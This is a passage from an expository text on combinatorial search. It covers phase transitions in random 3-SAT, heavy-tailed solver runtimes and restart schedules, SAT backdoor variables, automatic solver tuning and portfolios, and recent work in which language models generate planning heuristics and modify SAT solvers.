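Language models may also help with the work that Soar has always left to people. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a design in which a language model translates a person's instructions into symbols for a Soar agent, supplies common-sense knowledge, and turns the agent's answers back into ordinary language. The researchers had done little to connect a language model to this agent, although they had obtained knowledge from language models in other projects. If Soar resolves an impasse with a wrong answer from a language model, chunking may store the mistake as a rule, and Soar may then repeat it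 without asking again.

*NL2GenSym* (2025) has a language model write Soar rules from a description in ordinary language. In a water-jug puzzle, for example, the rules must propose filling, emptying and pouring, and give preferences among them. The system runs the rules in Soar and uses the results to correct them. This can expose a rule that doesn't run or doesn't help solve the puzzle. But if the language model misinterprets the description, the rules may run without errors and solve a different problem.

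## Why some problems are hard: phase transitions and heavy-tailed runtimes

Chunking made some Soar tasks ten times faster and others four times slower. Running times vary much more than that in SAT and constraint solving, even between problems of the same size. Unless P = NP, some formulas must take very long to solve, but worst-case complexity theory doesn't show which ones. To find them, researchers needed problems whose difficulty they could control.

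In random 3-SAT, a program generates a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses. For each clause, it picks three different variables at random and negates each with probability one half. The formula does not represent any particular real-world problem, and its difficulty depends mainly on *n* and the ratio *m*/*n*.

### How many clauses are too many

A clause with three literals is false only if all three are false, so any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8. It satisfies all *m* clauses with probability (7/8)^*m*. There are 2^*n* assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

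2^*n* × (7/8)^*m*

The probability that a formula has a solution can't exceed the expected number of solutions. If *m*/*n* is greater than ln 2 / ln(8/7), about 5.19, the expected number shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so almost every large formula is unsatisfiable.

In experiments, the change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable comes earlier, near a ratio of 4.27, and gets sharper as *n* increases. With 1,000 variables and 4,500 clauses, the expected number of solutions is about 10^40, yet almost none of these formulas has a solution. The average is high because a few rare formulas have a huge number of solutions.

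Solutions also come in groups, since changing a variable that no clause depends on gives another solution. *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem* (Cook and Mitchell, 1997) describes a better upper bound, found by counting only solutions in which changing any single variable from false to true would break a clause. Every satisfiable formula has at least one such solution, and there are far fewer of them. This lowered the upper bound from 5.19 to 4.64, and considering changes to two variables lowered it to 4.598. The lower bound at the time, 3.003, came from an algorithm that almost always finds a solution below that ratio. Later work narrowed the range to between 3.52 and 4.49.

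Nobody has proved that random 3-SAT has a fixed threshold. Ehud Friedgut showed in 1999 that for each *n* the probability of a solution drops sharply around some ratio, but his theorem allows that ratio to drift as *n* grows. *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (Ding, Sly and Sun, 2014) proves that the threshold is fixed if clauses have enough literals, though it does not specify how many. It also proves that the threshold is exactly where physicists had predicted with methods developed for disordered magnetic materials. The figure of 4.27 for three literals comes from the same kind of calculation, which agrees with experiments but is not a proof.

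For long clauses, the expected number of solutions gives a very accurate estimate of the satisfiability threshold. The estimate is too high by only about half a clause per variable, and with ten literals per clause the threshold is around 709 clauses per variable. According to Ding and colleagues, formulas with *k* literals per clause remain satisfiable up to a ratio of order 2^*k*, but the best algorithm with a proven guarantee finds solutions only up to a ratio of order 2^*k*(ln *k*)/*k*.

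### Easy, hard, easy

Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991), in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, looked for the hard cases of several NP-complete problems. One was finding a Hamilton circuit, a route through a graph that visits every node once and returns to the start. They generated random graphs with different average numbers of connections per node, 20 graphs for each setting, and ran a backtracking search on each. The search quickly ruled out a circuit in graphs with few connections and quickly found one in graphs with many. It took longest on graphs with an intermediate number of connections, where the chance of a circuit changed from almost 0 to almost 1.

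Cheeseman and colleagues found the same pattern in graph colouring, which earlier researchers had considered almost always easy. They first simplified the graphs, for example by removing any node with fewer neighbours than there are colours, because such a node can always be coloured last. After such simplification, most of the graphs in earlier studies were not near the boundary. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the cheapest tour of a set of cities, they varied how much the costs differed and found the hard cases between the two extremes. If all costs are equal, every tour is optimal, and if they differ greatly, the few cheap links largely determine the tour.

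Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, ran large-scale experiments on random formulas and counted the recursive calls made by a version of DPLL, the search procedure without clause learning. In their results for 50-variable formulas, which Cook and Mitchell reproduce, the median number of calls is low when the ratio of clauses to variables is below 3, then rises steeply and peaks near the ratio at which half the formulas are satisfiable. Above a ratio of 6, the median is much lower than at the peak but still higher than at small ratios.

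With few clauses there are many solutions, so most guesses can still lead to one. With many clauses, a wrong guess soon causes a contradiction. Near the threshold there are few solutions or none, but many assignments satisfy nearly all the clauses, so the solver has to go deep into each attempt before it reaches a contradiction. The experiments also cast doubt on earlier tests of SAT algorithms. Most had used formulas from the easy regions, where a program might solve a formula with thousands of variables with two or three backtracks.

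Cheeseman and colleagues conjectured that every NP-complete problem has a boundary of this kind, and that problems solvable in polynomial time have none, or have one only at a small, fixed size. The claim about polynomial-time problems is wrong if the boundary is the point at which solutions disappear. Random formulas with two literals per clause have a threshold at a ratio of exactly 1, yet a program can solve any of them in linear time. Random XOR formulas, in which each clause requires an odd or an even number of its variables to be true, also have a threshold. A program can solve them as linear equations, but a SAT solver limited to resolution takes exponential time on the unsatisfiable ones. So a problem can have a sharp threshold without being hard, and its difficulty can depend on the method used to solve it.

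Local search shows a similar difference on random 3-SAT. WalkSAT starts with a random assignment, then repeatedly picks an unsatisfied clause and flips the value of one of its variables. At 4.24 clauses per variable, it solved about half of a set of formulas with 2,000 variables, taking an average of about an hour each. At the time, DPLL had little hope of solving many formulas with much more than 400 variables. WalkSAT can never prove that a formula has no solution, but only about half of these formulas should have had one, so it probably solved most of the ones that did.

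### Above the threshold

Formulas above the threshold are easier than those near it, but they are still hard. Václav Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that for any fixed ratio in the unsatisfiable region, there is a constant ε > 0 such that almost every large formula has no resolution proof shorter than 2^(ε*n*) steps. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* explains that this result sets a minimum for the running time of DPLL. It also sets one for clause-learning solvers.

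A higher ratio makes ε smaller, because the solver reaches a contradiction after fewer guesses. Cook and Mitchell report measurements by James Crawford and Larry Auton in which the work done by a refined DPLL solver grew roughly as 2^(*n*/19.5) near the threshold and as 2^(*n*/68) at higher ratios. Going from 200 to 400 variables would multiply the work by about 1,200 near the threshold and by about 8 well above it. Both rates are exponential, so the solver becomes impractical for large enough formulas in either region.

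### Ten thousand runs on one problem

Below the threshold, most formulas are easy, but Ian Gent and Toby Walsh found rare ones that took DPLL extremely long. Another solver, or the same one with a small change, often solved these formulas quickly, so the difficulty often depended on the solver as well as the formula. Cheeseman and colleagues had already seen something similar in graph colouring. Their program broke ties at random, and near the boundary its running time varied greatly even on the same graph.

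Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, measured this variation on a puzzle called quasigroup completion. The solver gets a square grid with some cells filled and must complete it so that every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. These puzzles are hardest when about 42% of the cells are already filled. Gomes and colleagues ran a complete constraint solver 10,000 times on an 11-by-11 grid with 30% filled, well inside the easy region, changing only the random choices between equally promising variables.

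On the grid problem, half of the runs finished after at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000. The average run length never stabilized, because occasionally a new run took far longer than all the previous ones and raised it. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, while 5% had not finished after a million.

In a normal distribution, extreme values become rare extremely fast. The long runs here followed a power law, called a heavy tail:

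P(*T* > *t*) ~ *C* *t*^(−α)

For a heavy-tailed runtime distribution, P(*T* > *t*) is approximately *Ct*⁻ᵅ when *t* is large, where *T* is the running time, *C* is a constant, and α determines how quickly long runs become rare. The mean is the integral of P(*T* > *t*) over all *t*, which is infinite if α is at most 1. The variance depends on the integral of *t* × P(*T* > *t*), which is infinite if α is at most 2. For example, with α = 1.5 the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and with α = 0.6 neither is finite.

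Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998), in *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*, estimated the tail exponent α at 0.7 for scheduling a tournament of 12 teams. At that value, waiting ten times as long reduces the share of unfinished runs only by a factor of about five. Strictly speaking, the mean runtime is finite, because a complete search of a finite problem always ends, but the upper limit is so large that no run will reach it on a problem of realistic size.

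A simple model shows how a backtracking search can produce such a tail. Suppose an early wrong choice leaves the solver in a subtree with no solution, which it must search completely before it can undo the choice. If each further level of this subtree is half as likely but triples the work, a subtree with *d* levels takes 3^*d* steps to search and occurs with probability (1/2)^*d*. Because the work grows exponentially while the probability shrinks exponentially, the runtime has a power-law tail with α = ln 2 / ln 3, about 0.63.

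### Starting again

If some runs are short and others are almost endless, the solver should stop early and restart with new random choices. Suppose a run takes 1 second with probability 0.1 and 1,000,000 seconds otherwise. The mean is about 900,000 seconds. If the solver stops every run after 1 second, it needs ten runs on average, or 10 seconds. Long waits also become very unlikely, because the chance of failing *r* times in a row decreases exponentially, as 0.9^*r*.

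Gomes and colleagues tried different cutoffs on a delivery-planning problem with trucks and aeroplanes, which they translated into SAT and solved with a randomised version of Satz, a DPLL solver. The last column gives the average number of backtracks needed to find a solution, including those in failed runs.

| Cutoff (backtracks) | Runs that succeed | Average total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
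| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 16,000 | 14% | 107,611 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

With the best cutoff, more than 99% of runs fail, but each run is so short that the solver still finishes sooner than with any other cutoff. The solver averaged 95 seconds, while the original Satz, without randomness or restarts, took 108 minutes. On a circuit-design problem, the time fell from more than 24 hours to 165 seconds. The researchers found these cutoffs by trial and error, and the figures don't include the time spent finding them.

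Restarts don't help everywhere. On a large Blocksworld problem, Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tail, and restarts cut the time only from 30 minutes to 23. If a formula is unsatisfiable, the solver has to complete a proof, so Gomes and colleagues raised the cutoff gradually to make the search eventually complete. Wörz and Lorenz proved in 2021 that restarts are useful for any algorithm whose running times have a long tail. In such a tail, a run that has already taken a long time will probably continue for much longer, so a fresh run is likely to finish sooner.

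### Luby's schedule

In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman worked out what to do when nobody knows the distribution of running times. If it is known, they proved, the best policy is to use the same cutoff every time. If it isn't, the solver can use runs of these lengths:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The sequence grows by repeating everything so far and then adding a run twice as long as the longest one. The first 15 runs include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets 8 units of time in total. The solver therefore spends a fair share of its time on runs of about the best cutoff length, whatever that length is.

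If the best fixed cutoff gives an expected time of *L*, this schedule takes at most a constant times *L* log *L*. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman also proved that no schedule chosen without knowing the distribution can guarantee a better bound, apart from the constant. In the example with the million-second runs, the schedule averages about 17 seconds with a one-second unit, compared with 10 for the ideal cutoff. A much smaller unit would take longer, because the solver would waste time on runs too short to succeed.

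The theorem assumes that each run starts from scratch, but a clause-learning solver keeps its learned clauses when it restarts, so later runs differ from earlier ones. Later versions of MiniSat use the schedule anyway, with a unit of 100 conflicts, while Glucose restarts when its recent learned clauses look worse than usual. Strategy schedules in theorem provers exploit the same variation in runtime by also changing the prover's options.

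### A few variables that settle the rest

SAT solvers often solve industrial formulas with more than a million variables, but they can fail on random formulas near the threshold with well under a thousand. Industrial formulas have clauses of many lengths, and their variables are connected in patterns that come from a circuit or a plan, so the ratio of clauses to variables can't explain the difference in difficulty.

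Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman proposed an explanation in 2003 based on backdoors. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once the solver has given them the right values, lets a fast procedure such as propagation solve the rest of the problem. In the four-step formula for the truck problem, driveAB₂ and unloadB₃ form a backdoor. If both are true, propagation works out the values of the other 47 variables. With a strong backdoor, the fast procedure can solve or refute the remaining formula whatever values the backdoor variables are given, so strong backdoors also help with unsatisfiable problems.

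Williams, Gomes and Selman found a backdoor of 12 variables in a delivery-planning formula with 6,783 variables, and one of 53 in a circuit-design formula with 8,704. The 12 variables have only 4,096 combinations of values. In hard random 3-SAT formulas, the backdoors found were about 30% of the variables. Small backdoors also help explain heavy tails, since a run that happens to pick the backdoor variables early finishes at once, while another may search among the rest for a very long time.

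But a small backdoor helps only if the solver finds it. There are about 10^37 ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783, so a solver can't try them all and depends on its usual rules for choosing variables. Backdoor size is also a poor guide to difficulty in some tests. Philip Kilby, John Slaney, Sylvie Thiébaux and Toby Walsh reported in 2005 that DPLL's running time seemed to increase with the size of strong backdoors, but they found no such relation for ordinary, "weak" backdoors.

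### Treewidth and communities

Other measures start from a graph with one node per variable and a link between any two variables that appear in the same clause. Treewidth measures how far this graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and a graph in which all *n* nodes are linked has treewidth *n* − 1. If the treewidth is *w*, a program can work through the graph piece by piece and solve the formula in time roughly proportional to 2^*w* × *n*. A formula with a million variables and treewidth 10 would take about a billion steps. But in random 3-SAT near the threshold, treewidth grows in proportion to *n*.

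Low treewidth guarantees that a formula is easy for the right algorithm, but formulas with high treewidth can also be easy. A single clause with 100 literals links 100 variables to one another and raises the treewidth to at least 99, even though such a clause is easy to satisfy. Many industrial formulas that solvers handle well have treewidths far too high for the guarantee to be useful.

Community structure describes how well the graph divides into groups with many links inside them and few between them. The usual measure, modularity, is the share of links inside groups minus the share expected if the links were random. With ten equal groups and 90% of links inside them, modularity is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Carlos Ansótegui, Jesús Giráldez-Cru and Jordi Levy showed in 2012 that most industrial formulas have high modularity and random ones do not. In 2014, Zack Newsham and colleagues found that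 modularity and the number of communities predicted the running time of clause-learning solvers on industrial formulas better than the numbers of variables and clauses did.

This is only a correlation, and exceptions are easy to construct. Adding many small, easy groups of clauses to a hard random formula raises its modularity but leaves the hard part as hard as before. In 2016, Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia proved a stronger result: a generator that imitates industrial formulas by placing most clauses inside communities can produce highly modular formulas that almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs. Industrial formulas must therefore have some other useful property that the generator leaves out.

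In the broadest comparison I know of, Edward Zulkoski and colleagues (2018) tested backdoors, treewidth, community structure and other measures on nearly 7,000 industrial and hand-made formulas. Each measure alone was only weakly related to solving time. Certain combinations were much more strongly related to it, but a statistical fit to several measures doesn't show which of them, if any, the solver exploits.

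In 2021, Chunxiao Li, Vijay Ganesh and colleagues reviewed 25 years of such attempts and found no measure that both predicts running times well and provides a mathematical guarantee for most industrial formulas. They proposed measuring communities within communities, which rules out some of the known exceptions. Their measures were strongly related to running time, and a program that used them distinguished easy industrial formulas from hard random or hand-made ones with very high accuracy. That task is easier than predicting which of two similar industrial formulas will take longer, because random and industrial formulas differ in many other ways.

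## Where the guidance comes from: hand design, automatic tuning and generated code

Nobody has fully explained why SAT solvers handle most industrial formulas so well, but developers can still speed up a solver by trying changes and keeping the ones that help. They once did all of this by hand, and programs now do part of it. The guidance in a solver can therefore come from the person who states the problem, the designer of the solver, and a program that tunes the solver or writes some of its code.

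In GPS, the person who stated the problem also wrote the table of connections, which supplied most of the guidance. In planning, guidance comes mainly from designers, whose procedures compute a heuristic from any PDDL file. Designers also supply most of it in SAT solving, by choosing the rules for scoring variables and restarting. A constraint solver depends more on the person who writes the model, since one correct model of a problem can be solved many times faster than another. In theorem proving, a tuning program now contributes the most by finding strategies and fitting them into schedules, although people wrote the options that it sets. Soar starts with rules written by a person and adds chunks to them.

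### The no-free-lunch theorem

A theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 explains why a solver needs guidance that suits its problems. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) notes that people in operations research already knew the principle informally. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- There is a finite set of candidates and a finite set of values, and an objective function *f* gives each candidate a value.
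- Every possible function from candidates to values counts equally.
- The algorithm learns about *f* only by evaluating candidates, and it never evaluates the same one twice.
- Performance depends only on the values found, not on the computing time between evaluations.

Let *d* be the sequence of values that an algorithm has found after *m* evaluations. For any two algorithms *a* and *b*, and any *d*,

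Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*)

where both sums run over all functions *f*. On average, then, no algorithm beats random search.

A case with three candidates shows why. Each candidate is either good or bad, so there are eight possible functions. Whichever candidate an algorithm tries first is good in four of them. The algorithm finds its first good candidate on the second try in two more functions and on the third try in one more. In the last function, all three candidates are bad. Using the first result to choose the second candidate does not change these counts, because every combination of the remaining values is still equally likely.

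Most of the functions in this average have no structure at all. With 20 true-or-false variables there are 1,048,576 assignments, so there are 2^1,048,576 functions that mark each assignment as a solution or not. Descriptions of up to 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, can cover fewer than one in 2^1,000,000 of these functions. The problems that people write down for solvers all belong to that tiny fraction.

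Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes a sharper version of the theorem. All algorithms perform equally well over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that rearranging any function's values among the candidates always gives a function in the set. With three candidates and two values, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions have this property, and the share becomes negligible for larger problems.

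Igel and Toussaint consider it unlikely that practical classes of problems are closed in this way, and short formulas are a good example. The clause (p ∨ q ∨ r) excludes the one eighth of assignments in which p, q and r are all false. Scattering the same number of exclusions at random usually produces a set that no short formula describes.

SAT solvers and planners also violate the assumption about evaluating candidates, because they read the problem's specification. A clause with one literal rules out half of all assignments before the solver has tried any. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a solver that does well on all the problems people pose. But it implies that a black-box method that beats chance on some set of problems must fit that set in some way, whether a person or a program made it fit.

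### Tuning as a search through settings

Algorithm configuration is the automatic tuning of a solver's options. The inputs are the solver, the permitted values of each option, a set of training problems, a measure such as average running time, and a time budget. The output is one setting of all the options. ParamILS, a configuration program by Frank Hutter and colleagues, searches for it by local search:

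1. Start from the default setting, change one option, and run the solver on some training problems.
2. Keep the change if the measure improves, and continue until no single change helps.
3. Change a few options at random and climb again from there, returning to the earlier setting if the new one is worse.
4. When the budget runs out, return the best setting found.

SMAC, which Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown introduced in 2011, uses the results more fully. It fits a statistical model to all previous runs, uses it to predict which untried settings will perform well, and tests those against the best setting found so far.

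In 2007 Hutter, Domagoj Babić, Hoos and Alan Hu used ParamILS to tune Spear, a SAT solver with 26 options. Four values per option would give about 4.5 × 10^15 settings, far too many to try. The automatically tuned settings were on average 4.5 times faster on hardware verification problems and 500 times faster on software verification problems than the setting Spear's designer had carefully tuned by hand. A 500-fold average speed-up can depend heavily on a few formulas on which the old setting got stuck, but it still shows that the designer had missed much better settings. *ParamILS* (2014) also reports that tuning CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program that was already highly optimised, in some cases made it more than ten times faster on average on new problems.

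The tuned solver still accepts every formula, and its answers are as reliable as before. Only its speed depends on the training problems. Someone who moves from software to hardware verification can keep the code but may have to run the configuration program again.

### SATzilla and the choice of solver

A program can choose a different solver for each problem instead of looking for one good setting. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that runs a collection of solvers on training formulas, computes features of each formula, such as the ratio of clauses to variables, and learns to predict each solver's performance from those features. Given a new formula, SATzilla computes its features and runs the solver it predicts will perform best. Prover schedules, by contrast, can try many strategies in turn on the same problem.

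An early version of SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze in the 2007 SAT Competition. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (Nikolić, 2011) proposes a simpler way to choose a solver, which is to find the training formulas most similar to the new one and pick the solver that did best on them. The paper claims that this method is also more efficient than SATzilla.

SAT Challenge's *Results* (2012) allow a comparison with perfect selection, which would always pick the best solver for each formula. Each track had 600 formulas and a limit of 900 seconds per formula:

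| | Application | Hard combinatorial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selection | 568 | 529 | 558 |
| SATzilla, version for this track | 531 | 476 | 321 |
| SATzilla, one version for all tracks | 515 | 473 | 306 |
| Best ranked single solver | 475 (Glucose) | 367 (clasp) | 423 (CCASat) |

A 2011 version of the solver Lingeling, which the organisers ran outside the ranking, solved 488 application formulas, more than Glucose. SATzilla solved 531, closing a little over half of the gap between Lingeling's result and perfect selection. Preparing a version for application formulas added 16 solved problems, a modest gain for knowing in advance what kind of formula to expect.

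On random formulas, SATzilla lost to CCASat by 102. CCASat was probably not among the solvers that SATzilla could choose from. A selector makes better use of the guidance already in the solvers its developers give it, but it does not create new guidance.

### Evolving a heuristic for every domain

Language models can write new guidance. Gestrin and Seipp tried to produce planning heuristics that work in any domain, like those that designers write. They used an evolutionary loop, in which a program repeatedly modifies existing heuristics and keeps the better results:

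1. The program picks an existing heuristic and asks a language model to write a modified version in C++.
2. It compiles the code and runs it on a tiny problem. If that fails, it sends the error message to a language model for repair, up to four times.
3. It tests the heuristic on up to 100 training problems from ten domains. A quarter of the score depends on how many it solves and the rest on how fast.
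4. It stores the heuristic in a grid sorted by speed and by how well the heuristic guides the search. Each cell keeps only its best entry, so a slow, accurate heuristic doesn't have to compete with a fast, crude one.

Each run had 320 rounds and used three language models, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and MiMo-v2.5-pro, at an average cost of $16 to $33. Half of the runs started from FF's heuristic and half from blind search.

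The test had 720 problems from eight other domains, with 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory for each. The table compares the best generated heuristic with five of the 19 hand-made ones:

| Heuristic | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Best generated heuristic | 368 |
| h_add | 352 |
| FF | 350 |
| Number of unsatisfied goals | 334 |
| h_max | 153 |
| Blind search | 116 |

The crude count of unsatisfied goals did surprisingly well, solving only 18 fewer problems than the best hand-made heuristic. It takes almost no time to compute, so the planner can examine many more states. With this count, the planner ran out of memory on 336 problems and out of time on only two, whereas FF ran out of time on 318.

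The winning heuristic is a variant of FF. It counts the steps of a relaxed plan, then adds a penalty each time the plan changes a variable that it has already changed, and another penalty for each unsatisfied goal. In the truck problem, the relaxed plan of load, drive and unload has three steps. It changes the parcel's position twice, which costs 2 because that position is part of the goal. The parcel's unmet goal adds 3, for a total of 8:

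| State | FF | Generated heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 8 |
| After loading the parcel | 2 | 4 |
| After driving off empty | 3 | 9 |

The new heuristic's value of 8 at the start is twice the true cost of 4, but greedy search uses only the ranking of states. The new heuristic separates the good first move from the bad one more clearly, but the plateau that follows remains, because the value stays at 4 when the loaded truck drives to B.

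This heuristic came from a run that started with blind search and in which the language models never received FF's code. Gestrin and Seipp conclude that the models had memorised FF's algorithm. The models also received a description of the planner's programming interface, which includes a ready-made class for building the relaxed problem. Much of the winning program's guidance therefore still comes from designers, through the models' training data and the interface.

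The lead of 16 problems also calls for some caution. Gestrin and Seipp did only three runs for each combination of starting heuristic and reasoning effort, 18 in all, and chose which heuristics to highlight by their results on the test problems, which tends to overstate how good the best ones are. They also tested the heuristics only in plain greedy best-first search. Planners such as LAMA combine several heuristics, so the results don't show that a complete planner would improve. The generated heuristics can overestimate, which makes them unsuitable for finding optimal plans.

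### Heuristics for one domain at a time

A heuristic written for a single domain can use facts that a general one can't. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked language models for 25 Python heuristics per domain and kept the one that solved the most training problems. With heuristics from the best model, DeepSeek R1, the planner Pyperplan solved 373 of 720 test problems, compared with 243 using the FF heuristic and 120 using blind search. The generated heuristic solved more problems than FF in Blocksworld (66 compared with 24) but fewer in Floortile (4 compared with 10).

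The 373 is not comparable with the 368 for the best general heuristic, because two of the eight domains differ and Pyperplan is a slower planner. Both kinds of heuristic can handle a new goal or more parcels without new code, but for a new domain Corrêa and colleagues' method has to generate and test another 25 programs.

A score shows the language model that a heuristic failed but not where. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, replaced the score with a property that a program can check. They call a heuristic "direct" if every non-goal state that the search can reach by making only moves that lower the estimate has a move that lowers it further. Hill climbing with a direct heuristic reaches the goal without backtracking. Counting unsatisfied goals is not direct, because no move lowers the count in the truck problem's first state.

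When the checker finds a state with no improving move, it sends the state, its successors and their estimates to the language model, which writes a new version of the heuristic. The method needed an average of 3.4 versions per domain. Its heuristics solved 623.3 of 900 problems by hill climbing, averaged over three runs. The earlier method of choosing from 25 candidates, repeated with the same language model, solved 573 by greedy best-first search, and FF solved 298. The checker tested the property only on small training problems, but hill climbing got stuck only once in 2,700 attempts at test problems. The other failures were due to the time limit.

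Optimal planning needs a guarantee that the estimate is never too high. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026), the generated code only chooses which facts go into each pattern database, and the planner combines the databases in a way that keeps the estimates admissible whatever the choice. This planner solved 61 of 210 problems, while the best systematic method for choosing facts solved 75. The whole deficit came from Miconic, a domain about a lift, where the planner solved 4 problems and the systematic method solved 20. In five of the seven domains, the generated choices did at least as well as any of the systematic methods.

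Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, leave the code free and require a proof instead. GPT-5.6 Sol writes a heuristic for a domain together with a proof that it is admissible, and the proof assistant Lean checks the proof. For Miconic, the heuristic is

2 × passengers waiting + passengers aboard + other floors the lift must visit

A waiting passenger has to get in and out, a passenger aboard only has to get out, and each move reaches at most one required floor, so no action can lower the estimate by more than 1. Since the estimate is 0 at the goal, it can't exceed the number of actions still needed. The same formula gives 41 for the truck with twenty parcels, where the shortest plan has 42 actions.

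LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition problems, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. The Spanner domain accounts for 42 of the 60 extra problems, because the generated heuristic counts the spanners still within reach and detects when there are too few. In three domains that were not public before the experiment, LeanPlan solved 67 of 270 problems and Scorpion solved 51, so memorised benchmarks can't explain the whole advantage. But the experiment used only one run of the language model per domain, so the variation between runs is unknown.

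The proofs also depend on assumptions about the domain, for example that no block has two others directly on top of it. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before it searches and rejects any problem that violates them. It rejected three of the 1,170 test problems, one of which Scorpion could solve.

### SAT solvers rewritten by language models

In 2024, language models were far from writing a competitive SAT solver from scratch. *AutoSAT* (2024) describes an attempt in which they produced programs of under 1,000 tokens (word-like pieces of text), while even EasySAT, a very small clause-learning solver, has more than 5,000. Later work, such as AutoModSAT (*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, 2025), has therefore modified existing solvers.

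Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, let language models edit whole solvers, starting from five entries in the 2024 SAT Competition. In each of 70 cycles, one Claude model planned changes, another made them, and a cluster of 800 nodes tested the new solver on the 2024 competition's formulas. The three best solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas from the 2025 competition, which were not used in the tuning. On the same computers, that year's winner solved 334 and the runner-up, Kissat, solved 331.

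This is good evidence that the improvements carry over to another year's formulas, though it is weaker than a competition result because Yu and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and chose which of their solvers to report. Correctness also needed constant checking. The testing program removed eleven versions that crashed on some formulas and four that gave wrong answers or invalid proofs. Since SAT solvers already produce proofs, the researchers could reject such versions without understanding the code.

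### What people still supply

All these projects left some of the work to people:

| Work | Search method | Interface and instructions | Training problems | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestrin and Seipp | Greedy best-first search | Guide to the planner's C++ code | 100, from ten domains | Problems solved and speed |
| Corrêa and colleagues | Greedy best-first search | Planner code, two sample heuristics, checklist | 99 per domain | Problems solved, then speed |
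| Pereira and colleagues, direct heuristics | Hill climbing | Similar prompt, with counterexamples | Competition's training set | The direct property |
| Phung and colleagues | A* and a method for combining tables | Format for describing a problem | 129 per domain | States examined and speed |
| Pereira and colleagues, LeanPlan | A* | Library of proofs | 20 to 99 per domain | A valid proof and better results than Scorpion |
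| Yu and colleagues | Clause learning, from five existing solvers | Rules for planning, coding and testing | 2024 competition formulas | Correct answers and speed |

The instructions can contain a good deal of expertise. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues prompt the language model to identify the main bottleneck in the domain, find two or three lower bounds on the remaining cost, and combine them, as a human expert might when designing a heuristic. Yu and colleagues found that their system did consistently worse without an initial set of rules from people, even when it could write its own.

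The result also depends on how success is measured. Pereira and colleagues repeated their experiment on direct heuristics with the same language model and repair loop, but reported unsolved problems to the model instead of violations of the property. With hill climbing, the resulting heuristics solved 412.3 problems, compared with 623.3 in the original experiment. The language model wrote the code in both cases, but the idea of a direct heuristic came from earlier work by planning researchers.
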